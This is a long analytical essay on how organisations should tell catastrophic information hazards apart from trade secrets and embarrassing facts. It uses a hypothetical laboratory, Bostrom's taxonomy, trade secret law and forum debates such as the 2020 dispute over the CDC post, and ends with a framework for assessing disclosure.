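# Information hazards and ordinary secrets: why organisations should handle them differently

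## Three kinds of information that organisations keep secret

An organisation may keep true information private because strangers could use it to kill people, because competitors could use it to take its customers, or because it is embarrassing. People who work on biosecurity and the dangers of artificial intelligence often speak of "information hazards", or "infohazards", and usually mean information of the first kind. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the term broadly enough to include trade secrets and embarrassing information too. The difference matters when an organisation decides what to keep secret, because a rule written for "information hazards" can cover both a weapon design and an unflattering memo.

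A private biology laboratory might have three documents that its management wants to keep secret. The first describes a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. The second describes an unpatented process for producing an industrial enzyme, which lets the laboratory undercut its rivals. The third is a report by an outside investigator, who concludes that a director mistreated staff for several years.

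The pathogen method is a catastrophic information hazard, meaning information whose spread could raise the risk of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Most of the people it could kill have never heard of the laboratory. The enzyme process is a business confidence, which the laboratory keeps private because disclosure would lose it money or weaken its competitive position. If the process leaked, a rival would copy it and enzymes would probably get cheaper. The investigator's report is reputationally sensitive information, which is true information that would embarrass or discredit whoever holds it. Such information ranges from a wrong figure in an old grant application to years of bullying.

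### The broad definition

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. Under his definition the hazard is the risk, but nearly everyone now also uses the term for a document that contains the information.

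Information only has to risk causing harm to count as an information hazard. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, pointed out in 2020 that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group suggested a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but it seems wise to keep the possibility in mind. Otherwise, it warned, people could call all biological research an information hazard, and the term would be of little use.

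Bostrom distinguished six ways, or "modes", in which information can carry risk from one person to another:

- Data hazard: specific data creates the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is enough without the details, as with the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb.
- Attention hazard: someone points to an especially potent possibility among facts that are already public, and so saves an adversary the search.
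- Template hazard: people imitate a model, such as a rival firm's way of organising itself or a bad role model.
- Signalling hazard: an act or statement gives away some hidden quality of the person behind it.
- Evocation hazard: the manner of telling, for instance a very vivid description, sets off a mental reaction that dry prose would not.

The modes show how little information has to leak to create a hazard. The laboratory's written protocol is a data hazard. If a scientist tells a conference only that the modification works, that is already an idea hazard, because a capable group elsewhere now knows that the effort can succeed. A colleague who never saw the protocol could create an attention hazard by writing a review article that picks out the most worrying papers in the field, all of them already published.

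### Why the broad term does not isolate danger to the world

Bostrom also sorted information hazards by the harm they do, under more than two dozen headings. One is the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that another firm will obtain a company's intellectual property and weaken the company's market position. Another is the "embarrassment hazard", the risk that embarrassing facts about us will come out and cause distress or damage our reputation. He noted that such embarrassments can cost companies billions of dollars. By his definition, the enzyme process and the investigator's report are information hazards too, like the pathogen method.

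Bostrom's table also has no row for catastrophe. The pathogen method would count as an "enemy hazard" if the laboratory feared one particular adversary, and as a "development hazard" if all sorts of people might misuse it. Bostrom groups enemy hazards with intellectual property hazards, under "adversarial risks". Development hazards range from trivial to existential, and one of his examples is medical progress that reduces infant mortality and so might add to overpopulation.

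Harm also depends on whose point of view one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding and arrest him, the arrest harms him, though justly. Bostrom would not class that as a risk, but he accepted that it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. The director who mistreated his staff could likewise use Bostrom's paper, which founded the field, to argue that the investigator's report is an information hazard for him.

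Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms that information can cause. He did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, and he said that anyone who wanted to draw conclusions about policy would have to do both. He also remarked that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response at all, and that past restrictions on information "often served special interests". A manager who withholds a document because it is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense has identified a possible harm, but still has to establish whether that harm justifies secrecy.

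### The dispute over "infohazard"

People also disagree about what the short form, "infohazard", should mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, would reserve it for information that a person would rather not hear. The usual example is the ending of a novel that you are halfway through. In a July 2022 post, he asked people to stop using the word for information that is "collectively destructive". The post is indexed in *Information Hazards* on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this argument took place.

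Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from what the listener wants. You would pay a penny to avoid a spoiler, so a friend who keeps it from you is doing you a favour. If there were a cheap way to make a nuclear weapon out of household materials, learning it would do the average person no direct harm, and he might even profit by selling it, but everybody else would have reason to wish he had never found out. Yudkowsky also disliked the mystical air that "infohazard" had acquired from talk of ideas that damage whoever thinks them, and he did not want people to associate it with mundane dangers such as a weapon recipe. He settled on "exfohazard" for those.

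Yudkowsky's distinction goes against established usage. Convergence Analysis had already argued in 2020 that harm to the knower is only one kind of information hazard, and that people who restrict the term to it have misunderstood it. Biologists use the broad sense professionally. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, used it for research findings that could help someone do harm, and argued that biological information is increasingly a greater security concern than biological materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", in a passage on why researchers find it hard to measure whether AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons. The LessWrong forum never settled the matter. Its definition comes with two examples, a formula for cold fusion in a garage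 and an idea that causes great mental harm, so it covers both things Yudkowsky wanted to separate.

He had a point about the confusion, since a spoiler and a weapon recipe call for different behaviour, and a listener who hears "hazard" will naturally take it as a warning for her own benefit. But his replacement term, "exfohazard", does not single out danger to the world any better than the old word did. In *Can Knowledge Hurt You*, a 2025 script for an educational video, Liu and Writer set out a classification by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Sandberg separated information that harms the knower directly, information that harms by spoiling a state of mind, as a spoiler does, and "external" hazards that let someone do harm more generally. Liu and Writer treat "exfohazard" as a synonym for the external ones, and their first examples are classified military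 plans and corporate trade secrets. The laboratory's enzyme process would therefore be an exfohazard. In a comment on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a reader defined the word even more broadly, as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked", which covers any secret.

From here on, this report uses "information hazard" in its broad 2011 sense and "catastrophic information hazard" for the narrow category. It uses "infohazard" and "exfohazard" only when discussing writers who use those terms.

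### The narrow category

A catastrophic information hazard differs from other secrets because the harm it can cause is enormous and falls on the world at large, whatever happens to the holder. A secret must meet both conditions to belong in this category. A flaw in a popular brand of bicycle lock puts thousands of strangers at risk of theft but threatens nobody's life. A leaked formula may bankrupt a very large company, but the company bears that loss.

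The scale of the harm is harder to define than the victim. Liu and Writer give the example of fentanyl, an opioid. In the 1990s someone anonymously published online a simpler method of making it, and illegal laboratories adopted the method, which contributed to the present overdose crisis. Drugs of this type have killed hundreds of thousands of people. By number of deaths, this surely counts as mass death, but the deaths came over many years, and the published method was only one of several causes. It posed no threat to civilisation. A definition alone will not settle a case like this, so an organisation that meets one also needs tests.

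The definition can keep the category small. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for checking whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, offers a comparison from current practice. Its taxonomy separates rare knowledge tied to catastrophic risks from research with notable potential for misuse, which legitimate scientists should still be able to reach through controlled access. It separates both from ordinary biology, which includes harmless or commonly known facts about alarming subjects. According to *BioTIER*, only "a tiny fraction" of the field concerns activities like obtaining dangerous pathogens, evading biosecurity measures or engineering agents that could start a pandemic. *BioTIER* also acknowledges that the lack of a clear definition of "hazardous" information makes good safeguards hard to build.

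A vague definition inconveniences engineers, and it can also give organisations an excuse for secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for how researchers should publish their work, allows them to withhold dangerous results, but warns that this exception "risks becoming a cover for selective opacity" without a procedure for who decides and by what criteria. A narrow definition supplies part of the criteria. The investigator's report on the director plainly does not meet that definition, however much trouble publishing it would cause.

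### Business confidences and the law of trade secrets

The central kind of business confidence is the trade secret, which lawyers defined long ago. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information, including processes and formulas, can qualify if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, divides the same test into three elements, namely that the information is actually secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it so, and that its value comes from the secrecy.

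The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has the same three elements in slightly different words. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, traces the directive's wording to Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject, so a company faces much the same test in many countries.

The laboratory's enzyme process easily qualifies as a trade secret, provided that the laboratory has taken care to keep it secret. If the recipe hangs on the wall of a corridor that visitors use, the claim is probably lost. The law protects the owner against theft, bribery and broken promises, but it does not grant a monopoly. A rival may discover the process independently, or buy the enzyme and work backwards from it, although in Europe a contract can forbid working backwards.

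The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Section 18* (2008), a guide for investigators that the office withdrew in 2021, collects several old Ontario rulings on what counts as a trade secret. The techniques for building and testing the roof seals of SkyDome, Toronto's retractable-roof stadium, counted. A construction management group had seen them, but on express terms of confidentiality. Work plans and costings in bids for government contracts did not count, although the official who decided the case agreed that they were technical and commercial information. In another case, a research company lost because it could not show that anyone had made a reasonable effort to keep the material secret.

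A firm may still want to keep its bid costings to itself, and it can put a confidentiality clause in its contracts, so the category "business confidence" has to be wider than "trade secret".

None of these tests requires the owner of a trade secret to show that disclosure would hurt anyone else. The pathogen method might qualify if a vaccine company would pay for it and the laboratory had guarded it properly, but a court could decide that without considering how many people the method could kill.

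The director's allies would have a weak case for calling the investigator's report a trade secret. According to a recital to the European Union's directive, information has commercial value where its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's "business or financial interests", which a scandal does. But the same recital requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a later one denies protection where disclosure serves the public interest by revealing misconduct. The argument looks weaker still in the United States, where the value must come from keeping the information from people who could profit from it, because a rival could not use a staff complaint to make enzymes.

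### Embarrassing facts, and other people's privacy

Reputationally sensitive information has no such test. It would make its holder look worse if people knew it, whether or not they ought to know. Sometimes they don't need to. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seem to have voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seems to have fallen. Scientists in the laboratory may likewise need to be able to admit in private that an experiment was badly designed. But people ought to know if staff are being mistreated, so a single rule of secrecy can't cover all reputationally sensitive information.

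The investigator's report also contains personal data about third parties, which belongs to none of the three kinds. It names the people who complained, and perhaps quotes a doctor's letter about one of them. If these details got out, those people would suffer, but the laboratory might lose nothing and the world would be no less safe. Bostrom lists anonymity for patients and clients among the ordinary exceptions to openness at the start of his paper, before he turns to hazards. Protecting third parties is a separate reason for privacy, and it covers only the details that would expose them. The laboratory can remove the complainants' names and the doctor's letter and still release the investigator's conclusions about the director.

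## Why the reasons for secrecy differ

The laboratory's management could put the pathogen method, the enzyme process and the investigator's report in one safe and give the same three people the key. To show that this would be a mistake, one has to show more than that the documents differ. The differences have to affect how strict the secrecy should be, how long it should last, or who should be able to overrule it. The argument that they do goes roughly like this:

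1. If a catastrophic information hazard gets out, it mostly harms strangers. If a business confidence or an embarrassing fact gets out, it mostly harms the organisation that held it.
2. The harm from a catastrophe is vast and nobody can repair it. An organisation can usually recover from lost sales or a bad name.
3. Outsiders often have a claim to know about an organisation's misconduct. They have no such claim to a method for killing people.
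4. An organisation gains from hiding its trade secrets and its embarrassments. It need not gain anything from hiding a dangerous method.
5. The owner of a trade secret may publish it at any time. Nobody may accept a catastrophe on behalf of everyone else.
6. Secrecy rules should fit the reason for the secrecy.

Together, these claims support separate rules for each kind of secret. Most of the claims have exceptions, and the one about who gains is weaker than it seems.

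### Who gets hurt, and how badly

Most victims of the pathogen method would be strangers who never agreed to the risk. According to *What are information hazards?*, an introduction to Bostrom's idea, information hazards are perhaps most worrisome when they threaten people other than those who know the information. A leak of the enzyme process would mainly hurt the laboratory, and people who buy enzymes might even benefit.

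Leaking an ordinary secret can also harm people other than its holder. The laboratory's technicians could lose their jobs if a rival copied the process, and a scandal would hurt junior scientists who did nothing wrong. Bostrom notes that intellectual property theft can damage whole sectors of the economy, because firms that cannot profit from their research have less reason to do any. (In a footnote he allows that some areas may have too much legal protection, so that easier copying would benefit society.) All of these harms are far smaller than those of a pandemic.

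Secrecy can hurt strangers too. If the investigator's report stays in the safe, the director may mistreat the next group of staff, who took their jobs without knowing what the investigator had found.

Even a small probability of harm is worth worrying about when the harm would be very large. The influenza of 1918 probably killed more than 50 million people. Suppose that publishing the laboratory's method would create a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that size. The expected toll would be 500 deaths (50 million divided by 100,000), although most people would treat so small a risk as zero. The method might therefore not be worth publishing even if it were quite useful to vaccine researchers.

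Any leak is irreversible, whether it reveals the method or an ordinary secret. The genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza are already public, as Bostrom notes, and nobody can recall them. Nobody can make a rival forget the enzyme process either, or make newspaper readers forget the director. The leaks differ in how much of the damage people can repair afterwards. A court can order a thief to pay for a stolen process. The laboratory can dismiss the director, apologise, and slowly persuade good scientists to work there again. No similar remedy exists for people killed using the method. An exception among ordinary leaks is a false accusation, which can ruin a person's life for good in a way that money may not put right.

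### What outsiders have a claim to know

The investigator's report would change how people deal with the laboratory. A scientist considering a job there would want to read it, and so would a charity about to renew a grant. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good with limited resources, one commenter asked how a fact could pose a "reputational risk" if the people who deal with the organisation would be fine with it.

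If an organisation expects a fact to damage its reputation, it expects other people to care about that fact, which is some evidence that they have a use for it. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may also react badly to a manager's illness or religion, which is none of their business, or overreact to a clumsy remark in a private meeting. But it favours disclosure, while the organisation will naturally treat the expected damage as a reason for silence.

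Outsiders have some claims to information about dangerous work. The laboratory's neighbours can reasonably ask whether it handles lethal pathogens and who inspects it. A health agency may need the details to prepare a vaccine. Neither claim requires the laboratory to publish the method. Outsiders have even less claim to information about the enzyme process, although if it poisons the local river, they have a claim to know about the poison.

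### Who gains from silence

Most people who keep secrets do so to benefit themselves or their group. Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thought the idea of an information hazard was distinctive because it involves a different motive. He argued that academics often hide their work, but usually for selfish reasons that everyone recognises as a breach of their shared ideals. He thought it much stranger for a researcher to hide a discovery out of impartial concern for humankind. He did not claim that selfish secrecy is always wrong, and a firm that guards its recipes is doing nothing shameful.

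Others in the discussion doubted that altruistic secrecy was so new. One said that governments have repeatedly played down epidemics for the public's own good, and that censors have always appealed to the welfare of children. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the claim about motive. People who hide things for selfish reasons can also say they are serving humankind, and some will believe it.

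Even a sincere secret-keeper may benefit from secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that among insiders "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status" and that this access is the main source of power for many of them. If the pathogen method is also a trade secret, the laboratory profits from keeping it from rivals, but this doesn't make the method any less deadly.

You can't tell whether information is dangerous from whether its holder benefits from silence, but you can tell how far to trust the holder's word. A laboratory's opinion that a method is dangerous is decent evidence if the laboratory has nothing to gain by saying so. But if it would lose its largest donor when a report comes out, someone else should judge whether the report is dangerous.

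### Who can give permission

Suppose a friend tells you in confidence that he was once sacked for drinking at work. The fact is sensitive because he minds people knowing it, so you need his permission to repeat it. If he stops minding, you are free to tell others.

A discussion on LessWrong took up the harder case, in which someone tells you an "exfohazard". The participants mostly had in mind insights that would speed up dangerous AI. One participant observed that this kind of secret is easier to betray than a personal one, because the danger is supposed to be a fact about the world, on which the person who told you has no special authority. If you find the supposed danger ridiculous, you can tell yourself that the information is safe to share. With a great deal apparently at stake, hurt feelings may not seem much of a reason to keep quiet.

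The original post proposed that if colleagues tell you something that is dangerous according to their view of the world, you should keep it to yourself even if you disagree with that view. Researchers hold very different views of the risk, and the correct one may look absurd to nearly everyone who doesn't hold it. If researchers felt free to repeat whatever they personally found harmless, the one who was right could not tell anyone about the danger without risking that the information would spread.

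Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid you to mention birds. The author therefore added an exception for anything you already knew or later discovered for yourself. An advantage of this exception is that telling you a secret almost never makes you more likely to spread it. It still could if a half-remembered hint steered your own research towards the same discovery and you sincerely believed you had got there alone. A commenter suggested replacing the sharp line with a time limit, so that if you would have worked the secret out in a week anyway, your colleague could ask you to keep it for only a week.

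The ordinary rule for secrets is that you don't share what a colleague told you in confidence without her permission. This protects trust between colleagues, and it works as well for an enzyme process as for a dangerous pathogen method. But it doesn't address the danger to other people. If a scientist tells you about the pathogen method and later says you may publish it, your duty to her has ended, but everyone else is in as much danger as before. The rule also lets you share a method you discovered yourself, even though it can kill as many people as one you heard about in confidence.

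Permission therefore works differently for each of the laboratory's documents. The owners can publish the enzyme process whenever they like. The complainants should have a say over the parts of the investigator's report that identify them, but the director has no veto over its conclusions. Even a unanimous vote of the board would not make the pathogen method safe to publish, since the people at risk are not on the board. A scientist who disagrees should not settle the matter by posting the method online either. He may be right that the danger is exaggerated, but if everyone who knows a secret acts alone, the person who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for all of them.

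### Why not one strict rule for everything?

Someone could accept all these differences and still prefer a single rule, because staff would find it easier to remember and a rule strict enough for the pathogen method would surely protect everything else.

The documents need protection from different people. In a comment on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, one reader argued that anyone serious about infohazards must consider the intelligence analysts of rival superpowers, and doubted that any website could keep out a determined government. Precautions strong enough to stop a government make no sense for the enzyme process, which the laboratory's technicians need every day. They would do harm if applied to the investigator's report, because they would also keep it from the regulator and the next job applicant.

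A shared rule can also weaken the protection of dangerous material. Another forum contributor warned that people who trust a procedure to protect ordinary sensitive information may come to assume that it also secures hazards of global significance. He recommended several procedures for different kinds of private information. The warning is his opinion, and he gave no evidence of how often people make this mistake, but it is plausible. For example, staff who mostly see the label "confidential" on files about salary disputes may not learn to be careful when it appears on information about a pathogen.

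### Could a scandal be a catastrophic risk?

The most serious objection to separate treatment accepts that catastrophes matter more than embarrassment. Suppose the laboratory also runs an early-warning system for new diseases, which lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people by one in 10,000 and so saves 5,000 lives in expectation. The director bullied perhaps a dozen people, but if the investigator's report comes out, donors will leave, good scientists will follow them, and the laboratory will lose half its capacity. On these figures, publication would lead to 2,500 more deaths in expectation.

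Publishing the report would add a risk five times as large as the one chance in 100,000 given as a reason for hiding the pathogen method. The definition of a catastrophic information hazard doesn't obviously separate the two cases, because on these figures the report seems to meet it too. If the danger to the world justifies hiding the method, it is unclear why it wouldn't also justify hiding the report.

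In early 2020, *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, a post on LessWrong, listed actions by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the United States' public health agency, that its authors considered misleading. Some readers thought the post itself was an information hazard. One recalled that in 2009 many people had said they would want a vaccine against that year's influenza and then refused it when it arrived, and feared the same would happen with a coronavirus vaccine if the public stopped trusting the agency. Another objected to attacking the credibility of the only institution able to respond just as the epidemic was accelerating. A user asked the site to delete the post.

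Ben Pace's *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020) explains why Pace, an administrator of the site, refused to remove criticism of a government agency. He said that he would pull a post that explained how to build a pathogen capable of killing 1% of humanity or more, and talk to its writer, but criticism of the agency seemed to him a different matter. His household was then trying to decide whether it was safe to go to the grocery store or accept parcels, and he wanted to know when he could rely on the agency's advice and when he had to work things out himself. He also thought that institutions are most likely to reform in the middle of a crisis, and that a better agency would be worth a lot in some future, worse pandemic.

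Pace considered how the post might kill people. It could go viral and convince the public that the agency was incompetent. If the agency later recommended a mass quarantine, people might then follow the letter of the advice but not its spirit. His first reply was that this would not be an existential catastrophe. That was true of the coronavirus, but it doesn't answer the objection in general, because the laboratory's early-warning system is supposed to protect against something much worse. Pace also appealed to Bostrom, whom he read as arguing that open discussion no longer takes priority when existential risk is at stake. But Bostrom ends his 2011 paper with two possible responses, tighter control of some research and a firm commitment to free inquiry, and does not choose between them.

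Pace's other reasons go further, and four replies to the objection build on them or add to them.

### The replies

The first difference is how the harm comes about. A donor who reads the investigator's report and stops giving has learnt something true, and what he does with his money is up to him, though the laboratory may think he is making a mistake. With the pathogen method, the victims make no decision, because the information gives a stranger the means to kill them. It seems reasonable to limit the narrow category to information that directly helps someone cause a catastrophe, and to leave out information that merely makes people think less of an organisation.

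This will not persuade someone who only counts deaths, since a death counts the same either way. But even they should care that other people's judgement can correct the laboratory's mistakes. Donors may move their money to a better-run warning system, in which case the net loss is far smaller than 2,500 lives and there may be a net gain. Pace gave the example of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. When it began to criticise charities that were saving lives in poor countries, one could have accused it of killing people by cutting those charities' funding. He thinks the criticism was worth it many times over, because donors found far more effective charities. The laboratory can also answer its critics by telling them more, whereas no further explanation makes a published pathogen method harmless.

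It is not always easy to distinguish informing people from equipping them to do harm. Pace suggested that he would take down articles that taught people how to escape a quarantine. He later added that the example was less clear than he had thought, because many people give such advice out of distrust of the government, and some people broke quarantine in protest. He wrote that he would need to think more before he could state a rule with confidence.

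The second reply is that the laboratory is judging its own case. It supplied both the estimate of how much its warning system helps and the forecast that a scandal would halve its capacity. The director may even have helped with the calculations. Nobody can check the claim about one in 10,000 against experience, because the pandemic it concerns has never happened. A claim about the pathogen method is also hard to check, but an independent biologist could read the method in confidence and say whether it would probably work. Pace put the point more bluntly, saying that he is sceptical whenever someone tells him not to criticise a powerful organisation because it might lose power, and that he never agreed to keep quiet for its sake.

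The third problem is that the argument applies to far too many cases. If admitting the wrong figure in the old grant application reduced the laboratory's capacity by 1%, the same arithmetic would give 50 deaths, so the laboratory should hide the error too. By the same reasoning, a rival that hired away its best virologist would be a danger to humanity, and so would any journalist who asked about the director's expenses.

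Applying the argument only to scandals that would cripple the organisation produces an even odder result. The laboratory would have to admit minor errors but could conceal serious ones, and the director's case for secrecy would grow stronger as his conduct got worse.

The last, practical reply is that people tend to discover what was hidden, and they punish a cover-up on top of the original offence. Suppose that the scandal would do the laboratory harm *C* if it published the report now, and a greater harm *D* if a newspaper later found out that the laboratory had hidden it. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the expected harm from secrecy is *qD*, so secrecy is the worse choice whenever *q* is greater than *C/D*. If a discovered cover-up would do three times the harm, the laboratory should publish unless it is at least two-thirds sure that the secret will hold for good. A dozen former employees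 know what the director did, and it would be rash to assume that all of them will stay silent.

This last argument is weaker than people often suppose. We only hear about the cover-ups that failed, so we don't know how many succeed, and an organisation with very few witnesses might expect to get away with one. On the other hand, the formula leaves out what happens in the meantime, when the director is still in charge and the problem may be getting worse. Bostrom gives a much larger example of what people will do to avoid embarrassment. He writes that the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan both lasted longer because leaders expected that admitting defeat would damage their reputations.

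Of the four, the second and third are the most important. Even someone who cares only about how many lives are saved should distrust a calculation that the interested party made for itself and that would excuse almost anything.

### PR and reputation

Anna Salamon's *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021) distinguishes a good reputation from a quiet press, which the objection treats as the same thing. According to Salamon, people managing PR try to predict which words or actions will upset others, especially the media, and avoid them. They have no fixed standard to meet, and they easily come to fear imagined dangers and end up communicating very little. People protecting their reputation or honour try to keep to certain standards and to be known for doing so. Her example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who take care to pay their debts and to make sure everyone knows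 it.

If the laboratory's managers think about PR, they will ask how a newspaper would write up the investigator's report, and the obvious choice is to keep it in the safe. If they think about reputation in Salamon's sense, they have to ask what the laboratory wants people to rely on it for. If it wants people to know that it takes complaints seriously, it has to act on the report and let people see that it did. Hiding the report might make the laboratory appear to meet that standard for a while, but it would no longer be meeting it.

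The words themselves don't guarantee any of this. Families and armies have hidden many disgraceful things to protect their honour, and several readers of the post were puzzled that Salamon put "reputation" on the good side, since it seemed to them exactly what PR people look after. One reviewer accepted that keeping to a standard and avoiding upset are different procedures, and that avoiding upset has no natural limit. He was less sure that the labels fit, and he treated the claim about jumping at shadows as something for people to test on themselves. Another wished Salamon had given examples from her own life.

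Not everyone can ignore PR. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who broadly agreed with Salamon, thought that a candidate for political office has to worry about it more than a small organisation that hardly speaks to the public. Good conduct also doesn't stop false rumours. Salamon wrote in a comment there that people should attend to the "aspects of reputation they actually care about" and not worry about PR as such, which would still allow an organisation to correct a falsehood.

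The forum discussion of the CDC in 2020 included a short exchange on the same confusion. One participant had claimed a consensus, in biosecurity and among effective altruists, that people take information hazards too lightly. Another strongly disagreed and wished that people would talk less about infohazards, "in particular when people talk about reputational risks". The first conceded that the term was probably overused for reputation and admitted to having used it that way in the same discussion, by lumping different things together. We can't tell from one exchange how common the habit is. But the first participant was worried about public health and had no scandal of their own to hide, so people can evidently make this mistake in good faith.

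### When an organisation may still stay quiet

The objection is partly right. An allegation that nobody has investigated may be false, and if it is, donors who act on it are not exercising informed judgement. One critic commented on Pace's post that the article about the CDC was full of factual errors and unreasonable criticisms, and that it not only discussed the agency's failures but told readers who knew nothing about the disease to stop listening to the agency. If that was fair, the critic had a good reason to want the article corrected, whether or not it was an information hazard. The laboratory can likewise wait for an investigator to finish before it names anybody, but in this case the investigator has already finished.

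The reason for protecting the complainants' privacy also still applies, since it never depended on the laboratory's importance and would be the same if they worked in a shop.

The laboratory may also need time to fix weaknesses before disclosing them. If the director holds the only password to the early-warning system, it makes sense to appoint a deputy and change the password before announcing that he has gone. If the report mentions that the pathogen store has a broken lock, the laboratory should leave that sentence out until someone has fixed the lock. Pace himself named pathogen designs and weaknesses that adversaries could currently attack as the two things that biosecurity people agree on suppressing. But a new lock takes a few days to fit, so the laboratory can name the date on which it will publish the rest, instead of promising to do so "after the crisis". If Pace is right that institutions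 change most readily during a crisis, a laboratory that waits for calm may find that nobody is interested in reform any more.

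## How to tell which kind of information you have

Before the laboratory can set rules for its secrets, someone has to work out which of them could hurt the rest of the world. Sometimes the answer is obvious. When it isn't, the assessor can ask four questions, in this order:

1. What could a harmful or careless person do with this information that they could not do before?
2. Have people already published it, or could they easily work it out?
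3. Who would use it for protection?
4. Would it be as dangerous if the same fact concerned a rival organisation?

The procedure is this report's own, but much of it builds on the work of Lewis and colleagues, who advise biologists to consider what a finding adds to widely available knowledge and how much it would help good and bad actors. The procedure includes the question about rivals because assessors often work for the organisation whose secrets they are judging.

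An older test has only two steps. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects that aim to benefit the long-term future, summarises it in a reading guide. The assessor first considers the information's "potency", meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If the potency is high, the assessor then considers its "counterfactual rarity", meaning how few other people have the information or soon will. Both questions are sensible, but the test leaves out the people who would use the information for protection, and it has no check on an assessor with something to hide.

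### What could someone newly do?

The assessor should picture a particular kind of person and write down what that person could do after reading the document that they couldn't do before. "Terrorists might misuse it" is too vague, because the same biological fact can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue government and useless to a lone terrorist who has no laboratory. Lewis and colleagues point out that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge of how to do it, while one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

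Most dangerous projects require several pieces of knowledge, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to give away, and any piece matters less while many others are missing. The hardest piece may be skill at a delicate procedure rather than an experimental result, so a laboratory's training video could be more dangerous than its scientific paper. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) argue in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that recipe-like protocols and instructional videos reduce the skill a procedure demands, which makes it easier for bad actors and unqualified staff to carry out.

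Which kind of information you have can change over time. If a technique will soon become much cheaper, information that only a government can use today may be useful to a small group in ten years, and by then nobody will be able to retract it.

Information that could help a malicious person may also warn a careless one, and secrecy withholds it from both. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published an experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox. Their modified virus had killed vaccinated mice, and people feared that someone could modify smallpox in the same way and defeat the human vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

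### Is it already available?

Repeating a fact that everyone knows adds nothing, but few facts are that widely known, so the assessor has to consider who doesn't know this one. Lewis and colleagues think people can widely share information that is easy to discover if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, since those groups probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated misusers, most of them may never discover even an easy insight on their own.

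Experts are bad at judging which kind of information they have, because what they know seems obvious to them. Nonlinear's guide warns about this mistake, using the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. For years anyone could have tampered with the painkiller, but a run of poisonings began only after the idea was publicised. This is an attention hazard, and a literature search won't rule it out. An assessor who finds the fact in an obscure 1987 journal has learnt that experts could find it, but still has to ask whether anyone else would have looked.

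### Who would use it for protection?

The assessor should name the people who would use the information to protect others, and say which part each of them needs. A vaccine developer may need the whole method for modifying a pathogen, while a health ministry may only need to know that the modification is possible.

Withholding information can leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They got permission to publish without the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues say this attempt to act responsibly may have increased the risk, because far fewer groups could then work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Even in the worst case, the toxin would have been a new weapon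 of terror, well short of a global catastrophe.

### Would it be as dangerous at a rival?

The managers can test their reasons for secrecy by imagining that the same document came from a competitor in another city. The pathogen method would be just as deadly, and the broken lock on the pathogen store would be just as tempting to a thief. But if the investigator's report were about a rival's director, nobody at the laboratory would call it a danger to humanity, and most would think his staff and donors ought to know. This change of view suggests that the real concern is reputation. The managers would be delighted to see a rival's recipe for the enzyme process in print, so their concern there is money.

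A "yes" proves much less, because someone who is cautious about everything will say "yes" every time. If the rival works in the same field, the managers may also want to keep its scandal secret because donors might lose faith in all such laboratories. They can correct for this by imagining the same facts about an organisation whose success doesn't matter to them, such as a chain of garden centres.

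### Putting numbers on it

An assessor can combine the answers in a rough estimate:

*H* = Δ*p* × *N* − *B*

*H* is the expected net harm of disclosure. Δ*p*, the added risk, is the rise in the probability that someone uses the information and causes a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. *N* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. *B*, the protective benefit, is the expected number of lives disclosure would save, including those saved when scientists heed a warning. If *H* is positive, there is a case for secrecy.

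All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a finding would raise the chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million people by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 100 expected deaths. The one in a million might come from a one in 1,000 chance that a capable group tries to cause such an epidemic, and a one in 1,000 chance that the finding lets it succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Either guess could easily be wrong. If their product is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

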